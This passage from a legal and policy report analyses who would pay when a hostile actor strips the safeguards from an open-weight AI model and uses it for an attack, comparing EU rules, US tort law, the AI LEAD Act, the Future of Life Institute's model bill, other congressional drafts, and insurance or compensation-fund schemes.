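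A could instead clearly exclude the EU from its release. A company that then built the model into a product for the EU would become the model's provider, with duties for a model it did not train. Law-abiding Europeans would lose access, but D could still download B's copy.

If A released the model in the EU and neglected its duties, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, given its worldwide turnover of €400 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the damage in version two. If A had tested a stripped copy and taken reasonable measures, it would owe no fine in either version. A would still have to report serious harm to property, even if the damage were below the $1 billion minimum in California's SB 53, but it might never learn that D had used its model.

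Compensation depends on whose property D damaged. Suppose that of the $50 million in version one, a power company lost $45 million and households lost $5 million. Only the households have a claim under the directive, and they must persuade a court that a model is defective if anyone can remove its refusals for $200. A would reply that the refusals worked when it released the model and that B destroyed them. The households could answer that the weakness was there from the start. If the court agreed with them, D's crime would not reduce A's liability, and A would owe the full $5 million.

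The households might be able to claim compensation within the EU instead of pursuing A abroad. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer or authorised representative liable, and the representative that A appointed under the AI Act might qualify. Anyone taking that job would therefore want A to provide insurance or a large deposit first. The insurance premium would depend on how dangerous the insurer thought a stripped copy could be, so A would have to pay for part of that risk before publishing the weights.

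## United States federal proposals on liability for open weights

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. American victims of an attack with a stripped model would have to rely on tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on when one person must compensate another for an injury. No American court appears to have decided whether an original developer is liable under that law for harm done with a copy that someone else stripped. Members of Congress and an advocacy group have proposed several ways to change the law, but they disagree about who should pay when B and D can't.

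### Negligence when somebody else removes the safeguards

To win a negligence claim against Lab A, the victims would have to prove that A owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their loss.

A would probably first dispute that it owed a duty of care. People generally owe others reasonable care when their actions create a risk of physical harm, but they rarely have to control what strangers do. The nearest precedent may be *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty, in how they marketed and distributed their guns, to people shot with illegally obtained ones. The court feared almost limitless liability. It also noted that the victims hadn't shown how much careless distribution added to the danger from all the other guns, a point close to the marginal risk argument for open weights.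 A's victims could reply that the plaintiffs in *Hamilton* didn't claim the guns were defective, whereas their complaint is about how A built its model.

American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose better data filtering would have cost A $1 million and lowered the chance of D's attack by 1 in 1,000. In version one of the standard case, the attack does $50 million of damage, so the filtering would have prevented an expected loss of $50,000 and A was not careless to skip it. In version two, the attack does $2 billion of damage, so the filtering would have prevented an expected loss of $2 million and A should have paid for it.

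Causation is probably the hardest part, because both B and D acted deliberately after A had finished. Arnold (2023) warned in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that courts may treat criminal acts or alterations to a model as intervening causes that end the developer's responsibility. Victims would then get nothing if the only people left to sue were small, hostile actors with little money.

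That outcome is not inevitable. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. B's stripping fits this rule well because it was almost certain to happen. D's attack is less clear, but courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not the details. If A's own tests had shown that a stripped copy could break into computer networks, A could hardly call a break-in unforeseeable. The same tests might also be A's best evidence that it took care, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether to run them.

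The victims may not know whose model D used. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers whether existing doctrines, including market share liability, can deal with harm from AI. California's Supreme Court adopted market share liability in 1980 for women injured by a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. Each company paid in proportion to its share of the market. If A's model accounted for a tenth of the relevant stripped copies, A would owe $5 million in version one. But AI models are not identical, and the New York court refused to apply the doctrine to handguns partly because they are not identical either.

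Strict product liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, but it applies to products, and American courts have traditionally treated software as a service. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes about product liability from the defence side, notes that some recent decisions have let product claims against software and AI systems go ahead. A victim today would therefore have to bring an expensive lawsuit that depends on several unsettled questions, against a defendant that may be abroad.

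*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt whether US law covers AI agents that act on their own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) also describes existing liability law as inadequate for such agents. For lawsuits to replace regulation, Congress would probably have to make them easier to win.

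### The AI LEAD Act and changes a developer expects

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. It has no minimum model size, so it could apply to a small image model as well as Lab A's model. Its definition of harm includes damage to a person's finances or reputation and some kinds of emotional distress. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude would have suffered harm under that definition, but not under California's vetoed SB 1047.

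A victim could win against a developer in any of four ways:

- The developer was careless in designing the system, which includes choosing its training data and fine-tuning it.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The developer made a definite promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

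The last of these is strict liability, which does not apply to a developer when the harm was "solely caused by a substantial modification". This seems at first to protect A, because D attacked with B's modified copy of A's model.

The definition of a substantial modification removes most of that protection. It covers only a deliberate change that alters the product's design, purpose, function or intended use and that "was not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" when the product left the developer's control. Stripping a model's safeguards plainly alters its design. But on the natural reading of the last condition, a change does not qualify if the developer either authorised or reasonably anticipated it.

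If A released its model under Apache 2.0, it authorised everyone to modify the weights, so B's change probably doesn't count. If A used Meta's terms, it did not authorise B to remove safeguards, but it had good reason to expect that somebody would. Thousands of stripped models are on Hugging Face, so A would have trouble persuading a court otherwise.

A developer might try to strengthen its case by announcing that its safeguards are permanent, but the announcement could count as one of the definite promises for which the bill imposes liability. If the safeguards were then removed and the false promise was a legal cause of someone's loss, the developer would owe damages regardless of what it had anticipated.

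Even a modification that met the definition would excuse A only if it was the sole cause of the harm. Victims could argue that B merely uncovered an ability A had trained into the model. A would have a much better defence if a modifier had taught the model a new and dangerous ability that nobody expected. The bill therefore leaves the original developer responsible for predictable stripping and gives it some protection from liability for unpredictable additions. This is more sensible than the EU's one-third rule because it depends on who could foresee the danger rather than on how much computing the modifier used.

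The bill treats a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses or operates an AI system, as a developer if that person substantially modifies it. If stripping safeguards is too predictable to count as a substantial modification, this clause does not apply to B. The victims could instead argue that B designed the stripped copy, since the bill's definition of design includes fine-tuning, or that B intentionally misused A's model. B would be liable on any of these grounds, but owns only $100,000.

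### What victims would still have to prove

Even if A lost the modification defence, victims suing under strict liability would still have to show that the model was defective when A released it and that the defect was a "proximate cause" of their harm. The bill doesn't define proximate cause, so A could argue that D's crime broke the chain of causation. The victims would have a good answer, because the bill's definition of an unreasonably dangerous product includes foreseeable misuse, but a judge would have to accept it.

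The bill also never defines a defective condition. Lanphear points out that most states distinguish several kinds of defect, while this bill groups them together and leaves courts to decide what counts as a defect in software. A court could treat refusals that anyone can remove for $200 as a defect or as an ordinary limitation of open weights.

A claim for careless design has a clearer test. The victims must normally identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In a case about a biological weapon, they could point to O'Brien and colleagues' filtering, which required little computing and withstood long fine-tuning. In a hacking case like D's, they would have weaker evidence, since Moonshot's removal of security data left most of its model's hacking ability in place. They might argue that A should have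 kept the weights private, but a court may regard a hosted model as a different product rather than a safer design of the same one.

Victims don't need to show that an alternative design existed if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". A file whose only function is to make sexual images of a named woman would likely meet that standard. The bill is therefore better suited to the harms that open models have most clearly caused than to the disasters legislators usually discuss, provided the victim can find whoever made the file.

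Under the bill, an AI system that violates an applicable safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses, while compliance counts only as evidence in the developer's favour. Lanphear calls this biased and more aggressive than the EU directive. But it would give safety rules more force. If Congress required developers to test copies with safeguards removed, skipping the test would expose a developer to victims' claims as well as a government fine.

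The bill is less clear about who can sue. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section creating the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals. In the EU example, the households that lost $5 million could sue, but the power company that lost $45 million might have no claim under the bill and would then have to rely on state law.

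The bill is also unclear about how much A would pay. Where a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, it makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". "Jointly and severally liable" would let victims collect the whole sum from A, but the rest of the phrase would limit A to its own share. In version one, where A bears 10 per cent of the responsibility, it would end up paying $49.8 million under the first reading or $5 million under the second. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, mentions joint and several liability but not the limit to each party's portion, which suggests that the sponsors meant the larger figure.

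Finally, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm came earlier. This could help people already injured by models whose safeguards were removed, but it would also hold developers liable for decisions they made under different rules. It can't make past releases safer, because developers can't recall them.

### American firms that use foreign models

The AI LEAD Act has an unusual rule that could apply when a model's developer is outside the United States. If the developer is not part of the lawsuit because it is insolvent, beyond the court's authority or otherwise out of reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but will probably find it no easier to reach than the victims did.

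Suppose an American company builds a customer-service agent on a Chinese open-weight model, and the agent leaks customers' bank details because of a defect in the model. The company did not cause the defect or modify the model, but it can still owe the full loss if the Chinese developer is out of reach. If it had used a model from a solvent American developer that was also a defendant, the court would have had to dismiss the company from the case, unless the company was at fault in some other way.

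This adds a hidden cost to a free model. If a company faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 million judgment, using the foreign model adds an expected $50,000 a year in liability. A company that saves $200,000 by using the model would still choose it, but would have a reason to test it carefully and buy insurance. One that saves $20,000 would switch. Companies would also have to check a domestic developer's finances, since a deployer stays in the case if the developer can't pay "any likely judgment".

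The rule works well for harm that an American company's own product causes. It puts the cost on a business that chose the model, can test it and has assets in the country. Both of Shavell's conditions for extending liability, assets and control, are at least partly met.

The rule does much less in the standard case, where the deployer is D, who is already liable and has almost no money. American companies that use A's model for ordinary business didn't deploy D's copy, so the rule gives victims no obvious claim against them. The host, C, has money, but it counts as a deployer only if it uses or operates the AI system. A host that only stores files probably does neither, but one that runs the model on its own servers for visitors might. If C counted as a deployer and A were out of reach, C could owe everything A would have owed, so it would have a strong incentive to stop running models from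 developers without American assets.

The bill would also require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a model there. If the developer didn't, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying any AI system in the country, but the order wouldn't remove copies of the model that other people had already uploaded. Having an agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but the agent wouldn't have to hold any money or pay any judgment. In the EU, by contrast, a foreign developer's representative may be liable for a defective product.

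### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Tort law already imposes strict liability for a few activities. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite, uncommon activities that can endanger others even when done carefully. Someone who blasts rock near a town pays for the damage however well they planned the explosion. A court could in principle treat the release of a very capable open-weight model the same way, but doing so without direction from a legislature would be a bold step.

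Such instructions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The institute campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, and in July it published this model bill for legislators to adopt. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

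- 100 deaths
- 500 serious injuries
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion of property damage

Once harm reaches this level, the developer of the model that caused it is strictly liable, and the victims don't have to prove a defect. For five years after releasing open weights, the developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later deployment or "derivative model". B's copy is a derivative model, and its misuse is foreseeable, so the bill settles most of what victims would have to argue under the AI LEAD Act.

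The bill exempts deployers, distributors, infrastructure providers, universities and end users from this liability. The exemption for distributors appears to protect hosts such as C, though the bill's summary doesn't mention hosts by name. B would owe nothing under the bill because it isn't a frontier developer, but other laws would still apply to B and D. The bill would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability, so Meta could not use its indemnity clause to pass this cost to the businesses that adapt its models.

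Putting all the liability on A gives it a strong reason to consider the danger before deciding whether to release the weights. It also removes other useful incentives. C would face no liability under the bill for ignoring an obviously dangerous copy, although C is best placed to take it down. The bill does keep existing negligence law, which might cover an especially careless host.

Oddly, the threshold makes liability all or nothing. If D did $990 million of property damage and nothing else on the list happened, A would owe nothing under the bill, but another $10 million would make it liable for all of the damage. The bill softens this a little by also adding up harm over any 12-month period, so twenty attacks like version one within that time would together reach $1 billion. This partly addresses harms that are each too small to attract attention, but someone would have to connect the attacks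 to the same original model.

The five-year limit is also a compromise. It lets a developer or an insurer estimate how much it might owe. An old model will often matter less because defences improve and attackers move to newer models, but its weights can still be used after five years. If B made a new stripped copy in the fifth year and D used it in the sixth, A would no longer be liable under the bill.

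The institute justifies strict liability partly by arguing that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb. The possibility of such large losses is also a reason to doubt that strict liability would compensate everyone. If A owns $500 million, the victims in version two can collect at most a quarter of their loss. If A's assets are all abroad, the victims may collect nothing, because the bill exempts the American businesses that would have to pay in A's place under the AI LEAD Act.

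### Newer bills and drafts

The other recent proposals concentrate on preventing accidents or on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are drafting the SAFE AI Act. An announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks for frontier developers, as well as civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could pass stronger rules. The announcement does not mention open weights or a right for victims to sue. Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases, reports that the sponsors released draft text for discussion on 2 December 2026.

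Civil penalties would not compensate anyone, and an emergency order has the same weakness as the shutdown orders proposed in California. However, the SAFE AI Act's rules could help victims if combined with the AI LEAD Act, because breaking an applicable safety rule would then make the product defective.

Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) on 7 October. Targeted News Service describes its purpose as holding developers accountable for harm caused by their agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This could matter a great deal because licences and contracts leave third parties out. For open weights, much depends on whether an agent still counts as the original developer's after someone else has stripped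 the model's safeguards and another party has set it to work on a private computer.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill. According to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), it would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. In the standard case, the downstream developer (D) would be the operator.

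*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that another group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was discussing rules that would apply before a model's release. They were considering a duty for developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a government power to block the release of unsafe ones. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published any text by mid-September. A power to block a release suits open weights much better than a power to order an emergency shutdown. The proposal would also override state AI laws, so its value would depend partly on the state laws it replaced.

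### The standard case under each proposal

None of these proposals is law. Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass as written. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again. Sponsors publish discussion drafts to get comments before introducing a bill.

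The table covers a case in which D attacked a power company in the United States, an American court has authority over A, and the attack came within five years of A's release. It includes ordinary tort law for comparison.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Version one, $50 million | Version two, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | In force, with no known ruling on stripped models | A pays only if it was careless and D's crime doesn't break the chain | Same test, but more precautions would have been worth their cost |
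| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate | A pays if victims prove a defect or carelessness that caused the harm; the power company may be unable to sue | Same test, and the bill may exceed A's assets |
| Future of Life Institute bill | Model text for legislators | A pays nothing, unless the attack seriously disrupted the power supply | A owes the full loss, whatever care it took |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | A may face civil penalties for breaking safety rules | Same, with an emergency power that can't stop existing copies |
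| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | A may owe damages if the harm came from an AI agent that counts as A's | Same |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | D, and possibly A, may be liable if an AI agent did the hacking | Same |

An attack that did $50 million of damage to office computers would fall far below the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill, but an attack on a power company that caused a serious blackout could exceed it even if it did the same dollar amount of damage.

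If no American court had authority over A, the victims could sue only B, D and possibly C under most of these rules. The AI LEAD Act would let them pursue the deployer for A's share, but the deployer in this case is D.

### Whether liability would end open release

The main objection to these proposals is that developers would stop publishing weights, or that only foreign companies would continue to publish them. Arnold, who supports more liability, accepts that open release is a major source of innovation and that striking a balance will be difficult.

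The objection is partly right, because a developer gets only a small part of the benefit of a free model. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the weights is worth $30 million to developer A and $200 million to everyone who uses them. The release also creates some chance of $2 billion in damage, which A has enough money to pay for.

| Chance of the damage | Expected harm | Release worthwhile overall? | A's choice without liability | A's choice with full liability |
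|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20 million | Yes | Publish | Publish |
| 1 in 50 | $40 million | Yes | Publish | Withhold |
| 1 in 5 | $400 million | No | Publish | Withhold |

Without liability, A publishes even the model that does more harm than good, but full liability leads it to withhold one that would have produced a net benefit of $190 million. Making A pay for all the harm when it receives little of the benefit can therefore discourage good releases as well as bad ones.

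A broad law carries the greatest risk of overdeterrence. The AI LEAD Act could apply to a university group or a student who publishes a small model, and the cost of defending one lawsuit might be enough to stop them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to them, because it covers only very large models that have caused a catastrophe. It would lead few developers to stop publishing ordinary models. Developers near the threshold might withhold their most capable models, which would often be the right decision for a model that could plausibly help kill hundreds of people.

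The argument about foreign companies is harder to answer. An American lab can't easily move its assets out of reach of American courts, while a Chinese lab that only publishes weights may have no assets within their reach. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, an American business could use the Chinese lab's model without taking on any of this liability, which would put American labs at a disadvantage. The AI LEAD Act reduces that disadvantage by making the business liable in place of a developer the courts can't reach. Neither proposal would stop D from downloading a foreign model.

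Supporters can reply that someone still bears the cost of an attack when the developer is excused. In version one, the victims have lost $50 million. If A owes nothing and B and D can pay only $200,000, the victims are in effect subsidising everyone who uses a free model, including people far richer than they are. It is hard to see why a family that lost its savings should provide that subsidy.

This is a good argument for compensating victims, but it doesn't prove that A should provide all the money. If the public benefits from open models, taxpayers could pay some of the cost. Arnold suggests several other compromises, including strict liability only for the largest developers, a safe harbour that developers could apply for, and publicly subsidised platforms where researchers could work with models securely. A safe harbour could protect a developer that had filtered its data and tested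 a copy of the model with its safeguards stripped. This would reward precautions, but on its own it would not compensate people harmed by a careful developer's model.

Arnold also warns against a rule that punishes developers only when someone steals their weights. A company could avoid that liability by publishing the weights itself. A law that covers both theft and open release avoids creating this incentive to publish.

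### Insurance and compensation funds

The AI LEAD Act requires neither liability insurance nor a compensation fund. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its bill doesn't mention either, nor does the SAFE AI Act's November announcement. This is a serious gap, because a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, and its victims may not be fully compensated. If the $2 billion loss has a 1 in 50 chance of happening, the expected harm is $40 million. But if A owns $500 million, it expects to pay only $10 million and publishes anyway.

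Insurance would help with both problems if the premium reflected the danger. Shavell worried that insured people may become careless when insurers can't observe their precautions. An insurer of open weights has an unusual advantage because it could strip the safeguards from a copy of the exact model and measure what the copy can do before setting a price. A developer whose filtered model stayed harmless would pay less, and so recover some of the cost of protecting strangers. Estimating how often anyone would use a dangerous copy is much harder, and with so little history insurers might charge a great deal or refuse cover.

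The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear power companies to carry private insurance and limits their total liability. Under a later amendment, all of them contribute if the damages from an accident at one reactor exceed its insurance. A similar arrangement for frontier open-weight models might require A to carry $500 million of insurance and ten other developers to contribute up to $150 million each after a disaster, which together would cover the $2 billion in version two.

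Sharing the cost would give developers a reason to care about each other's releases, and perhaps to agree on minimum tests. But a careful developer would also pay for a careless one's mistake, and companies abroad might refuse to join. Congress could require developers to join the arrangement before offering large models through American hosts. A host can check the original developer's membership certificate far more easily than it can judge whether a model is dangerous, although it would still have to recognise copies uploaded under other names.

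A fund could also pay victims of smaller harms, such as fake nudes, without requiring them to prove which developer was responsible. These victims often can't identify the model or the person who used it. Congress could finance the fund with a levy on large training runs. A 1 per cent levy on A's $150 million of training computing would raise $1.5 million, and the same levy on a hundred similar models would raise $150 million. However, a flat levy would give developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because careful developers would pay the same rate as careless ones. Charging less for models that remain safe after fine-tuning would restore some of that incentive, but someone would have to test every model before release.
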